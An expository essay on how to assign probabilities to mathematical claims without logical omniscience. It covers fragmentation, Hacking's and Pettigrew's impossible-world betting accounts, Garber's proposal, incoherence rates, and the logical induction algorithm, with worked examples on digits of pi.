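Schwarz gives a chess example that doesn't depend on words. A weak player makes a move that allows checkmate in two. A friend then explains that the opponent can bring a bishop to a certain square, leaving the player only two replies, both of which lose. The player already knew how a bishop moves and could have checked each step, so the explanation gives him no new information. Schwarz concludes that the problem is "one of access, not ignorance". For the same reason, he doubts proposals that represent the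 player's mistake as some credence in an impossible situation where the move was safe. It is hard to say what that situation would be like, since the player never thought that the bishop was unable to move.

### Fragmentation

One way to model a failure of access is to divide a person's information into separate bodies, or *fragments*, each of which guides her in some circumstances. In 1982, Lewis gave an example from his own life, which Bjerring and Tang retell. He used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs cannot all be true, but he did not bring them together.

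*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) turns this idea into a theory of decisions. In their example, Professor Moriarty gives Watson a hard logic problem and threatens to explode a bomb unless Watson answers correctly within seconds. Moriarty has accidentally left the solution on a note nearby, so Watson should obviously look at it. But on the standard theory, Watson is already certain of every logical truth, so looking would be wasted effort.

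Even if we drop the demand for certainty and require only that Watson never give a claim less credence than something that *obviously* implies it, he would still have to respect conclusions that are far from obvious. If A obviously implies B, and B obviously implies C, his credence in C must be at least as high as his credence in A. The same applies to a long proof, which is a chain of such steps.

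Elga and Rayo instead put a separate, coherent set of credences in each row of the access table. A person should choose whatever is best according to the row for her present situation. Their example is a crossword solver stuck on a six-letter word ending in MT. "Dreamt" has a low probability in the row for that moment, although she knows the word and could spell it in an essay. In their view she is still confident that "dreamt" is a word spelled that way, because confidence is a feature of the whole table. This makes it harder to speak of a speaker's single actual credence, since the quiz player could sincerely say 70 per cent during the quiz and 99 per cent over dinner, after someone mentions why Canberra exists.

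The model can also represent thinking as making logical information available. Suppose someone offers Watson a bet on a complicated sentence that costs £5 and pays £100 if the sentence is true. The bet is attractive at any credence above 5 per cent, and at first he thinks the sentence might well be true, so he is inclined to accept. He then works through the parts of the sentence. Each step makes another piece of logical information available to him, until he sees that the sentence contradicts itself and declines the bet.

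Schwarz finds such models more promising than the alternatives but still much too crude. People can often combine two or three relevant facts and act on the result, but fail with seven or eight. A chess player who sees one move ahead but misses the second does not seem to keep the two moves in separate compartments. People also store information in different formats, and it may be hard to convert a memory into the format a question requires, or to find the memory at all.

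Bjerring and Tang make a related objection more formally. Each fragment is a set of possible worlds, and whatever follows from truths at a possible world is also true there. A fragment that contains a few premises and the general rules for reasoning from them therefore contains everything those rules can derive, however long the derivation. Someone who had the chess position and all the rules of the game in one fragment would know every forced checkmate. Elga and Rayo can reply that a fragment only has to include logical information about the sentences the person is attending to. But if she is attending to two sentences and to the rule for joining them with "and", it is hard to see why she could not also attend to slightly longer combinations of the same two.

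This objection seems strong against fragmentation as an explanation. To represent a player who sees two moves ahead but not four, the theorist has to decide in advance which inferences each fragment includes, and that is what the model was supposed to explain. Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, argues that talk of fragments does not usually refer to anything psychological. Soysal, in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, keeps the idea of metalinguistic ignorance but replaces fragments with a computational model of knowledge. Elga and Rayo offer the access table as a description of what information a person can use in which circumstances, without claiming that its rows match parts of the mind. Someone interpreting a stated confidence can use that description without knowing why the person's access is limited.

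### Stating the information behind the number

If the speaker does not say what information her number is based on, a listener may not know how easily it could change. A programmer who says she is 70 per cent sure that a function sorts every valid list may have tried six lists in a few minutes, or she may have spent a day on the code and been left with a doubt she could not resolve. Another ten minutes of testing might change her number a lot in the first case. In the second it probably would not, and her manager may do better to ask someone else to rewrite the function.

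A listener may also see a disagreement where there is none, or average two numbers that should not be averaged. Suppose Amy says she is 50 per cent confident that the prime ends in 1 or 3, while a friend who has noticed the pattern in the powers of 2 says 99 per cent. Both numbers may be reasonable given what each person has worked out. But somebody who averages them to about 75 per cent ignores most of what the friend found out. Lennertz discusses a similar puzzle about two people, one 75 per cent confident of rain and the other 25 per cent. If each is describing only their own evidence, their views are consistent, even though they seem to disagree.

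How to combine two people's numbers also depends on whether they are using the same information. Suppose two teammates are each 80 per cent confident that the answer is Canberra, and a third starts from even odds. If the first two have independent memories, the third can multiply their odds of 4 to 1 and get 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent. If both are remembering the same news broadcast, the second report adds nothing and the third should stay at 80 per cent.

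A speaker can prevent most of these mistakes with one extra sentence:

*I am __ per cent confident that __, based on __. I have not __.*

In the last blank, the speaker names the most useful check she has not done. The quiz player could say, "I am 70 per cent confident that it is Canberra, based on what I could remember in ten seconds. I have not looked it up." For the digit of pi, a speaker could say, "I am 50 per cent confident that it is even, based on having no reason to favour any digit. I have not calculated it." The programmer could say, "I am 70 per cent confident that it sorts every valid list, based on reading it once and trying six lists. I have not tried an empty one." If the wording of the claim is ambiguous, as with "the 12th digit of pi", the speaker should also say how she is counting.

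If she is recommending a number to someone else, she should say that too. The quiz player might tell her teammate, "I feel about 70 per cent sure, but you should probably say 90, because I am usually right about capitals." She may still leave something out, because people do not always know what has influenced them. She could mention the news reports without realising that Sydney's fame had lowered her confidence.

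## Giving probabilities to mathematical statements without logical omniscience

Amy's 50 per cent for the last digit of a large prime seemed reasonable, although it violates the axioms of probability. Leonard Savage, who did much to develop the modern theory of personal probability, admitted in *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967) that the theory had trouble with such numbers. He considered someone who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than she could win. The theory requires her to act on every logical consequence of what she knows, an idealisation philosophers call logical omniscience. Savage asked whether anyone could change the theory to allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that this would lead to a paradox, but he could not prove it.

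### Why a constant leaves no room for doubt

The standard mathematics of probability resembles Lewis's framework, but it uses a set of states, Ω, in place of his possible worlds. A random variable is a rule that assigns a number to each state. If Ω contains one state for each face of a die, "the number rolled" has a different value in each state, and a person can give each value a probability of 1/6.

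Now let X be the sixth decimal digit of pi. Pi begins 3.141592, so X is 2 however the die lands, and in every other state that Ω could contain. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, use this digit to explain Savage's difficulty. Because X = 2 in every state, no states remain for the other nine digits, and each of them has probability 0.

The betting argument has the same result. In de Finetti's version, a bookie announces a price p(X), and a gambler then chooses a quantity α, which can be positive or negative. The bookie receives

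α[X − p(X)]

and the gambler receives the opposite amount. Suppose the bookie has no idea what the digit is and announces 4.5, the average of the digits from 0 to 9. If the gambler chooses α = 1, the bookie receives 2 − 4.5 = −2.5 in every state. She does no better by giving "the digit is 2" a probability of 10 per cent. The gambler then buys a ticket from her for 0.10 that is certain to pay 1, and she loses 0.90.

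### Bets when nobody knows the answer

The gambler can be sure of winning only if he knows the digit, and a bet on the digit pays only when someone finds it out. Until then, one side of the bet is certain to win, but nobody knows which, so nobody knows of a set of bets that would refute a credence of 50 per cent. In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, also published in 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed that the betting argument should include every possibility the bettor has not yet ruled out, even if some are logically impossible.

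Suppose Ben has to bet on whether the binary product 1011 × 1101 contains more 1s than 0s, and Carla has to bet on whether there are more than six stops between two stations on the London Underground. Each has a credence of 50 per cent. Ben could find out in a minute with a pencil (the product is 10001111, so it does), and Carla could look at a map. Either of them would lose to an opponent who had already checked. On the standard theory, however, only Ben is incoherent. On Hacking's proposal neither of them is, which seems right, since each is unsure only because they have not done a quick check.

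In *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, Pettigrew (2020) turns this idea into a precise rule. A betting argument shows that someone's credences would lose her money at every possible world in some set, so we have to choose the set. If it contained only the actual world, every losing bet would be irrational. Following Hacking, Pettigrew uses the worlds that are *personally possible* for her, meaning those she has not ruled out by experience, reasoning or any other kind of thinking. A world where the sixth decimal digit of pi is 7 is logically impossible, but it is personally possible for someone who has not calculated the digit.

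Pettigrew's rule, Personal Probabilism, requires her credences to be a weighted average of the truth values at these worlds, where true counts as 1 and false as 0, and the weights add up to 1. It may be hard to say what an impossible world would be like, as Schwarz objected in the case of the chess player. Pettigrew takes no position on this and only needs each world to make each statement either true or false.

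He illustrates the rule with three sentences, A, B and C, where C is in fact "A or B". For someone who has not noticed this, all eight combinations of true and false are personally possible, so she may have any credences, even 0.9 in A and 0.2 in C. Once she notices that C is "A or B", only four combinations remain possible. Her credence in C must now be at least as high as her credence in either A or B, and no higher than the sum of the two. If she also learns that A and B cannot both be true, her credence in C must equal that sum. She therefore has to obey more of the ordinary axioms as she works out more of the logic.

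This partly answers Seidenfeld and colleagues, who had asked what Hacking's proposal left of the old distinction between coherent and incoherent credences. Someone with credence 0.9 in A and 0.2 in C is still incoherent, but only if she has noticed what C is.

Pettigrew also explains how she should change her credences. Suppose she knows that C is "A or B", and her credences in A, B and C are 1/4, 2/3 and 3/4. She is constructing a truth table of the possible combinations of truth values, which will show her whether A and B are both true. Only one set of weights on these combinations fits her credences.

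| A | B | A or B | Weight before | Weight if A and B are not both true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 2/12 | 0 |
| true | false | true | 1/12 | 1/10 |
| false | true | true | 6/12 | 6/10 |
| false | false | false | 3/12 | 3/10 |

If she learns that A and B are not both true, she deletes the top row and rescales the others so they add up to 1 again. Her credence in A falls from 25 to 10 per cent, in B from 67 to 60 per cent, and in "A or B" from 75 to 70 per cent. If she learns that both are true, all three rise to 100 per cent. Pettigrew shows that if she plans to update in a way that no set of weights can reproduce, a series of bets will lose her money in every world she considers possible.

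Pettigrew considers an objection that his rule still requires a limited form of omniscience. An agent might not notice that a statement is true at every world she has left, and the rule would still require her to be certain of it. He replies that her own thinking must have ruled out every world where the statement is false, and that she could not have done this without realising it.

This reply seems doubtful. Suppose a mathematician proves a lemma in March. In June she proves that the lemma implies a certain theorem, but she doesn't think of her result from March. Her March proof ruled out every world where the lemma is false, and her June proof ruled out every world where the lemma is true and the theorem false. That leaves no world where the theorem is false, so the rule requires her to be certain of the theorem. But she may not have put her two results together, just as Lewis failed to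 combine his beliefs about Nassau Street and the railway. Pettigrew could say that she rules out these worlds only when she combines the proofs. He would then need an account of how people reason from one step to the next, which he leaves to others.

Two other betting approaches limit what the traders can compute. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) combines probability with the theory of algorithms to model fair bets on unproven statements, and discusses markets where traders have limited computing resources for finding a guaranteed profit. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to every statement in a formal language and refines them over time.

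### Requiring less logic

Another repair keeps the axioms but requires a believer to respect fewer logical relations. In 1983 the philosopher Daniel Garber proposed that she need respect only the logic of words such as "and", "or", "not" and "if". "The sixth decimal digit of pi is 2" contains none of these words, so Garber's system treats it as a single unit. The rules connecting it to the definition of pi no longer apply, and she can give it any credence from 0 to 1.

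Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* mainly addresses a puzzle about science. Astronomers already knew about an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit when Einstein showed that his equations for gravity implied it. His result seems to have been a good reason to become more confident in the equations. But someone who is already certain of the drift cannot learn of it again, and a logically omniscient physicist would have known from the start what the equations implied.

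Garber's solution is to treat "the equations imply the drift" as a further statement that a physicist can be unsure about. Suppose she is certain of the drift and divides her credence like this:

- 20 per cent: the equations are true and imply the drift.
- 20 per cent: the equations are true but do not imply it.
- 10 per cent: the equations are false but imply it.
- 50 per cent: the equations are false and do not imply it.

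Her credence in the equations is 40 per cent. When she completes the derivation, only the possibilities with credences of 20 and 10 per cent remain, and her credence in the equations rises to 20/30, or about 67 per cent. Pettigrew points out that she needs the extra statement. If she only ruled out the possibility that the equations are true and the drift is not real, nothing would change, because she had already given it a credence of 0.

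Corfield (2009) notes in *Uncertainty in mathematics and science* that a philosopher of science might drop the assumption of logical omniscience for pure mathematics but still consider it fairly accurate elsewhere. The example of Mercury counts against this compromise, because the physicist's credence in a physical theory depends on a derivation she has not finished.

Garber's solution to the problem of old evidence is disputed. Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that it and later solutions like it have serious internal difficulties, and that no approach of this kind can solve the problem. Even if Howson is right, a physicist can still be unsure whether a theory implies an observation, and this kind of uncertainty is the part of Garber's proposal that matters for giving a probability to a digit of pi.

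A more relevant difficulty is that Garber's believer must still be certain of every truth that a truth table can establish. Pettigrew gives the example of Peirce's law:

((p → q) → p) → p

Here the arrow means "if … then". The formula is true whatever p and q are, and a table with four rows proves it. A student who has just learned to make truth tables may reasonably be unsure of the formula before she starts and grow more confident with each row. Garber's rules require her to be certain from the beginning. They also require certainty about an always-true formula with twenty different letters, whose table has 1,048,576 rows.

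Haim Gaifman goes further in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) by restricting the rules of inference, so that logically equivalent statements need not have the same probability. Arithmetic implies both "1 + 1 = 2" and "the sixth decimal digit of pi is 2", so the standard theory gives both probability 1. Under Gaifman's restriction, someone who has not worked out that they are equivalent can be certain of the sum and unsure of the digit.

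Seidenfeld and colleagues think that even these weaker rules are too strict, because the limits of a person's reasoning need not match those the rules assume. Someone might fail to see that Peirce's law is true but recognise a fact about prime numbers at once. They also object that none of the proposals, including Hacking's, explains how such a believer should make decisions. This is a serious gap, because Savage's problem was about someone who had to decide how to bet. Pettigrew later partly fills this gap for Hacking's approach by using the weights on personally possible worlds to calculate expected payoffs. When several sets of weights fit a person's credences but favour different choices, he counts a choice as required only if it is best on all of them.

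### Hiding the connection to pi

The statistician I. J. Good suggested a way to keep the ordinary theory without using all of one's information. He imagined a Statistician's Stooge, who examines data for the Statistician and reports only what she has told him to report. A believer should normally use everything she knows, which is called the principle of total evidence. The Stooge helps her avoid learning too much.

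Seidenfeld and colleagues apply this to pi. The Statistician knows only that pi begins 3.14159. She wants the probability that a random point inside a circle will fall in a square whose corners lie on the circle. If the radius is r, the square has area 2r² and the circle has area πr², so the probability is 2/π. She cannot calculate this beyond 0.6366 without the next digit of pi, so she is unsure of her own credence in an ordinary random event. She therefore can't tell whether it is worth paying 0.63662 for a bet that pays 1 if the point falls in the square. (The bet is very slightly overpriced, since 2/π is about 0.6366198.)

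The Stooge picks a circle of radius √2 centred at the origin, so that the corners of the inscribed square are at (±1, ±1). He draws 10^16 random points and checks whether both coordinates of each lie between −1 and 1. He tells the Statistician only whether each point fell in "a region", without saying that the region is the square. As far as she knows, the probability θ of landing there could be anything from 0 to 1, so she spreads her credence evenly over that range.

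In the example, a share of 0.63661977236 of the points land in the region. By Bayes' rule, the Statistician becomes more than 99.9 per cent confident that θ lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. The Stooge knows that θ is 2/π, so he divides 2 by each limit and finds that pi lies between about 3.1415920 and 3.1415930. He reports that the Statistician's credence in "the sixth digit is 2" is at least 99.9 per cent. They need so many points because random sampling is a slow way to calculate pi. With a million points, the typical error would be about 0.002.

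The advantage is that the Statistician's credences are never incoherent. Before the sampling, θ is unknown to her, like the bias of a coin, and she learns about it by ordinary statistics.

This requires the Statistician to ignore something relevant. If she learned that the region was the inscribed square, θ would become a mathematical constant for her, and spreading her credence over several values would be incoherent again. The Stooge has to use this fact to check the points. Seidenfeld and colleagues also ask how the Statistician could describe exactly what she knows about pi so that the Stooge could choose the right substitute for it. In their example, she already knows the first five decimals of pi, which place 2/π between 0.636618 and 0.636621, but the substitute has her start as if θ could be 0.1 or 0.9. It is also unclear what the Stooge would sample if she were unsure of a conjecture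 about all whole numbers.

### Measuring the incoherence

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane prefer to accept that an intermediate credence in a mathematical claim is incoherent and ask how incoherent it is. If a set of coherent probabilities is rounded to ten decimal places, they may no longer add up to exactly 1. The same can happen if they are rounded to two places, but the error is usually much larger.

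Their measure divides an opponent's guaranteed winnings by an *escrow*, a sum that reflects the size of the bets. The quiz player with credences of 0.7 for Canberra and 0.4 against it was sure to lose 0.1. If the escrow is the total of the most she could lose on each bet, it is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, and her rate of loss is 0.1/1.1, or about 9 per cent. With credences of 0.7 and 0.9, the rate would be 0.6/1.6, or 37.5 per cent.

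This version doesn't work for a single digit. Someone who sells a ticket on "the sixth digit is 2" for 0.999 is certain to lose 0.001, which is also the most she can lose. Her rate of loss is therefore 100 per cent, the same as if she had sold the ticket for 0.10. For mathematical claims, Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore use the size of the stake as the escrow. The two rates are then 0.1 per cent and 90 per cent, which seems to describe the difference much better.

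A bookie can also set separate prices for buying and selling, and decline to bet at prices in between. This helps when she can't settle on a single probability, but it doesn't solve the problem of betting on a digit whose value is already fixed. Unless she knows the digit, she can be sure of avoiding a guaranteed loss only if she buys at 0 and sells at 1, which amounts to refusing to bet.

The main gain is a result about learning, which bears on whether someone with incoherent credences has any reason to follow Bayes' rule. Suppose she gives three exclusive possibilities credences of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, although one of them must be true and the credences should therefore add up to 1. She has to price a bet on the last possibility against the first that is called off if the middle one is true. The usual formula gives 0.4/(0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.67. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that this price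 will not increase her rate of loss. Any other price from about 0.57 to 0.71 would also leave that rate no higher.

They then return to the random points, but this time the Statistician knows that θ is 2/π. She still spreads her credence evenly from 0 to 1, which is incoherent. If she applies Bayes' rule after each point, her credence will almost surely concentrate on 2/π and her rate of incoherence will fall to zero. This requires her to start with some credence around every possible value and to have coherent probabilities for the points given each value of θ.

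The result supports using Bayes' rule for calculations like this one, but it is less useful for choosing a starting credence. For a single mathematical claim, the rate of incoherence is the distance between the credence and the claim's truth value, which is 1 or 0. This is absolute loss, so a person who tried to minimise it would again have a reason to exaggerate. She also cannot calculate her own rate unless she already knows the answer. If her credence of 30 per cent in some digit turns out to be 70 per cent incoherent, this may be due to bad luck rather than bad reasoning.

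### Omniscience as an ideal

Some philosophers would leave the theory as it is. Declan Smithies argued in 2015 that ideal rationality requires logical omniscience, even if no human can achieve it. One can reach this conclusion by holding that we should believe whatever we have reason to believe, and that the truth of a tautology is itself a reason to believe it, so we should believe every tautology, however long. Smithies does not extend this view to empirical facts. The quiz player's 70 per cent for Canberra could therefore be ideally rational, while Amy's 50 per cent for the last digit of a prime could not.

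Pettigrew accepts that a being that can reason instantly and effortlessly never has a reason to stop before it knows every logical truth, though it may still have to spend time and effort gathering evidence about a place such as Australia. For anyone else, he thinks, being unsure of a logical truth is irrational only if the expected benefit of working out the answer outweighs the time and effort required. He says that he would be irrational to doubt one of De Morgan's laws, because he has derived it a hundred times while studying and teaching logic. A student who would find the derivation much harder might not be irrational to doubt it.

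The two views conflict only if Smithies's ideal is also a standard for judging Amy, and it seems a poor one. Someone might be certain that a remote digit of pi is even because he likes even numbers. If the digit is even, he will match the omniscient being exactly, while a careful person with a credence of 50 per cent will not. Smithies could fairly reply that the first person is not rational either, because he has no good grounds for his certainty. But this reply judges him by his grounds, and by that standard the careful person seems to be doing well.

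### Evidence for unproved conjectures

Someone who can reasonably be unsure of a mathematical claim still has to decide how unsure to be. The Goldbach conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody has proved it, but computers have checked every even number up to 4 × 10^18 without finding an exception. It would be odd for someone who knows this to be no more confident in the conjecture than someone who has checked only 4 = 2 + 2 and 6 = 3 + 3.

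The philosopher James Franklin argues that evidence of this kind supports a conjecture to some degree, whatever anyone believes. Logical probabilists, including John Maynard Keynes and Rudolf Carnap, held that there is an objective relation between propositions, which Franklin describes as "a kind of 'partial entailment'". The premises of a valid argument fully support its conclusion, and on this view the checked cases partly support Goldbach's conjecture.

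Conjectures are a good case for the logical view because mathematicians treat some as better supported than others, even though no chance process decides whether they are true. But Franklin's view also needs one of the repairs to the standard theory. If Goldbach's conjecture is true in every possible world, the standard axioms give it a probability of 1 on any evidence, so checking another billion cases cannot raise it. The partial support has to be relative to the cases people have checked and the theorems they have proved, not to everything else that arithmetic implies.

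Evidence can also strongly support a false conjecture. In 1919 George Pólya asked whether, for every whole number n above 1, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeated factors separately. This holds for every n up to 900 million, but it fails at 906,150,257. Someone who had checked the first 900 million cases would still have had good reason to become more confident in the conjecture.

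How much more confident she should have been depends on how likely a false conjecture of this kind was to survive so many checks, and mathematicians may reasonably disagree about that. MacFie accepts that fair bets on unproven statements have an inherently subjective element. Franklin's view requires the checked cases to support the conjecture objectively, but it allows two mathematicians who know about the same cases to assign it different probabilities, such as 95 and 99 per cent.

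## Revising a mathematical credence as the calculation proceeds

A chess player studies a position for ten minutes and becomes more confident that White can force a win. She has observed nothing new, since the pieces have not moved and she already knew the rules. The statistician I. J. Good used the term *evolving* probability, and later *dynamic* probability, for a probability that can change through thinking alone. He applied the idea to computer chess, where a program has to rate positions before it could work through every line of play.

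### A digit of pi, term by term

Suppose someone has forgotten the decimals of pi and wants to know the fourth. Before she starts, she gives each of the ten possible digits a credence of 10 per cent. She then uses a formula that John Machin found in 1706:

π = 16 arctan(1/5) − 4 arctan(1/239)

The second part is small and easy to calculate, at about 0.016736. The first part is a sum with infinitely many terms:

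16/5 − 16/(3 × 5³) + 16/(5 × 5⁵) − 16/(7 × 5⁷) + 16/(9 × 5⁹) − …

Because the terms shrink and alternate in sign, the running total is too high after one term, too low after two, too high after three, and so on. Pi therefore lies between any two consecutive totals. Suppose that at each stage she spreads her credence evenly over the range between the two latest totals.

| Terms added | Pi lies between | Credence that the fourth decimal is 5 | Credence that it is 6 |
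|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (not yet calculated) | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 3.1405970 and 3.1832637 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 3.1405970 and 3.1416210 | 10% | 12% |
| 4 | 3.1415918 and 3.1416210 | 28% | 72% |
| 5 | 3.1415918 and 3.1415927 | 100% | 0% |

The first three terms give her almost no information about this digit. After the fourth, only 5 and 6 are left, and 6 looks more likely because most of the remaining range lies above 3.1416. The fifth term rules out 6, so the digit is 5.

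She could have avoided this detour with a little more thought. The fifth term is less than one millionth, so after four terms pi could not be as high as 3.1416. If she had noticed this, she would have been sure of 5 after those four terms.

Arithmetic determined the limits in the table, but she got the 28 and 72 per cent by choosing to spread her credence evenly, and nothing so far shows that this was a good choice. Logical induction is an attempt to find a standard for such intermediate credences in every mathematical statement at once.

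### Prices, theorems and traders

Garrabrant and colleagues picture a reasoner who fills in a large spreadsheet. Each row is a sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and each column is a day. On day n she gives each sentence φ a number from 0 to 1, written Pₙ(φ). This number is her credence in φ. It is also the price in dollars at which she must buy or sell any number of shares that pay $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false.

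Meanwhile, a *deductive process* releases theorems. By day n it has released a finite set Dₙ, and it never withdraws any of them. The process could be a public database of machine-checked proofs, or Dₙ could contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner has to set good prices for sentences that the process has not reached yet.

A *trader* is a strategy for placing orders each day in response to the prices so far. It is *efficiently computable* if a program can produce its strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Such a trader can do more calculation on later days, but always a limited amount.

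The deductive process may take centuries to settle a sentence, or may never settle it. To value a trader's shares in the meantime, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every assignment of true or false to sentences that follows the rules for words such as "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in Dₙ true. These assignments are the worlds that are still plausible on day n. Many of them are impossible, like the worlds Hacking and Pettigrew allow for a bettor who has not done the calculation. Each plausible world gives a total value for the trader's cash and shares, and the trader's plausible wealth is the range of these totals.

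A trader *exploits* the prices if its plausible wealth, taken over all days, is bounded below but not above. In symbols, if Tᵢ is its trade on day i and W(…) is the value of its holdings in world W, the set

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W plausible on day n }

has a lower limit but no upper limit. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the prices. A sequence of prices that satisfies it is a *logical inductor*.

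For example, suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day and a trader buys one share a day. By day 10 the trader has spent $5 on ten shares. If the deductive process has not yet released the theorem, the trader may be $5 down or $5 up, depending on whether the sentence is true in the world considered. If the theorem appears on day 11, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, and each new purchase brings a certain profit of 50 cents. The trader never risked more than $5 and its gains will grow without limit, so it exploits the prices.

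A trader can also profit from sentences that the deductive process never settles. Suppose it buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. If the process then proves "φ or ψ", at least one is true in every plausible world. The shares are therefore worth at least $10, even if the process never proves either sentence.

The criterion is a weaker version of the rule against Dutch books. Under the original rule, a single bet by someone who had looked up a digit of pi would be enough to show that the reasoner is irrational. Here that bet does not matter, because its profit is finite. The reasoner fails the criterion only if a trader can make unlimited profit while risking a limited amount.

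### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any deductive process, an algorithm can produce prices that satisfy the criterion. One obstacle is that the prices have to take account of the traders' orders, which depend on the prices. Consider a sentence that is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. Traders should buy it below 50 cents, where it is true, and sell it at 50 cents or more, where it is false. If a trader switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, it buys or sells at every price.

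Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to change continuously as prices change. If a trader buys at one price and sells at another, there must then be a price in between at which it does nothing. The same applies to several traders taken together. Suppose that at price p one trader orders 4(0.9 − p) shares of a sentence and another orders 0.4 − p, where a negative order is a sale. Their combined order is

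4(0.9 − p) + (0.4 − p) = 4 − 5p

which is zero when p = 0.8. At 80 cents the first buys 0.4 shares and the second sells 0.4, so together they gain nothing whether the sentence is true or false. If they would still want to buy at $1, the price can simply be $1, since nobody can profit by paying $1 for a share that pays at most $1. With many sentences at once, the existence of suitable prices follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, as Oscar Cunningham explains in a comment beneath Yuan's post.

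The algorithm combines the traders into a single "trading firm" and sets prices against it:

1. It goes through a list of all efficiently computable traders and takes more of them into account each day.
2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down a copy's orders whenever they could lose more than its budget. It then multiplies the orders of trader k's copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b). Adding up the largest possible losses shows that the firm can never be more than $2 down.
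3. On day n it searches for prices at which the firm's combined orders for that day cannot gain more than 2^(−n) dollars in any world. The firm's total gain can therefore never exceed 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1.

Suppose that some efficiently computable trader exploited these prices. Its losses are limited, so one of its copies has a budget large enough that its orders are never cut back, and that copy gains without limit. The firm includes a fixed fraction of this copy's orders in its own, and all the other copies together can lose at most $2. The firm would then gain without limit too, which contradicts the third step.

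Copies that keep losing use up their budgets and affect the prices less and less, so the prices come to depend on the strategies that have not been losing.

### What the criterion implies

Garrabrant and colleagues derive the other properties of a logical inductor by describing a trader that would exploit any prices without them. The simplest property is that the price of each sentence eventually settles down. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60 as often as it liked. So each sentence has a limiting price, P∞(φ), and a similar argument shows that the limiting prices are coherent:

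- P∞(φ) = 1 if the axioms prove φ.
- P∞(φ) = 0 if the axioms refute φ.
- P∞(φ or ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ) if the axioms prove that φ and ψ are not both true.

Becoming certain of all and only the provable sentences in the limit is less impressive than it looks. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that anyone could do it by giving every sentence a probability of 0 and changing that to 1 whenever a proof of the sentence arrived. These probabilities would be useless until somebody found the proofs.

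Their more interesting theorems concern prices before a proof is available. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be a list of theorems that an efficient program can write down, however long their proofs are. Then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n increases.

Suppose a program always returns 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof exists, and it takes vastly longer to run on each successive input. Sentence n says that the program returns 0, 1 or 2 on input n. The sentence is easy to write down, but the deductive process may not confirm it until the program has finished running. If the process needs ten days for the second sentence, a hundred for the third and a thousand for the fourth, it falls further behind each time. Even so, for large enough n, the price of sentence n will be close to 1 by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after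 verifying enough of the earlier ones.

Digits of pi need a different theorem, because no known pattern gives the right answer each time. The choice of digits also matters, because if sentence n were about the nth digit, a trader could calculate it by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use the digit in position Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function. The first three values of Ack(n, n) are 3, 7 and 61, but the fourth has far more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

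Let φₙ be "the digit of pi in position Ack(n, n) is a 7". Suppose that no efficient method, even one that uses the market prices, can pick out an endless series of these sentences that are true more or less often than one time in ten. Then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 0.1.

If the price stayed at 15 cents, a trader that sold one share of each sentence would gain about 5 cents a share on average. The same reasoning applies to the other nine digits. The ten prices for each position must also add up to nearly 1, whether or not anybody can predict the digits, because exactly one of the ten claims is true. Once the deductive process has settled a digit, the price of each claim about it moves to 0 or 1, as the credences did in the table.

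The 10 per cent depends on the assumption that the digits are hard to predict, which nobody has proved for pi. If an efficient way to predict them existed, a trader could use it, and the prices would have to reflect that.

The theorems also limit how far examples can support a general claim. If the axioms do not prove φ, its limiting price is less than 1. So if Goldbach's conjecture is true but unprovable from the axioms, a logical inductor will never approach certainty about it, however many even numbers the deductive process checks. The philosopher Haim Gaifman proposed that a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a true general claim should eventually become certain of it. Garrabrant and colleagues gave up this standard because, they report, no computable method can meet it and also be coherent in the limit.

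### No expected change

The person calculating pi knew from the start that her 10 per cent for "the fourth decimal is 6" would not last. She expected to finish at either 1 or 0. But the average of these, weighted by her credences, was

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1

which is where she began. She thought a fall much likelier than a rise, but the fall would be only 10 percentage points and the rise would be 90. The same holds after four terms, when she was 72 per cent confident. She expected the fifth term to take her to 1 with probability 0.72 and to 0 with probability 0.28, which averages 0.72.

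Ordinary probability theory guarantees this for anyone who plans to follow Bayes' rule. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version for logical inductors. Since the prices come from a computation, the formal language contains sentences about the prices themselves, including future ones. Let m be a later day that is easy to work out from n, and let Eₙ be the average that the reasoner expects on day n. For any list of sentences that an efficient program can write down,

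Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[Pₘ(φₙ)]

and the difference between the two sides shrinks to zero as n increases. The intuition is familiar from the stock market. If people could reliably predict that a share would be worth more next month, they would buy it now, and today's price would rise.

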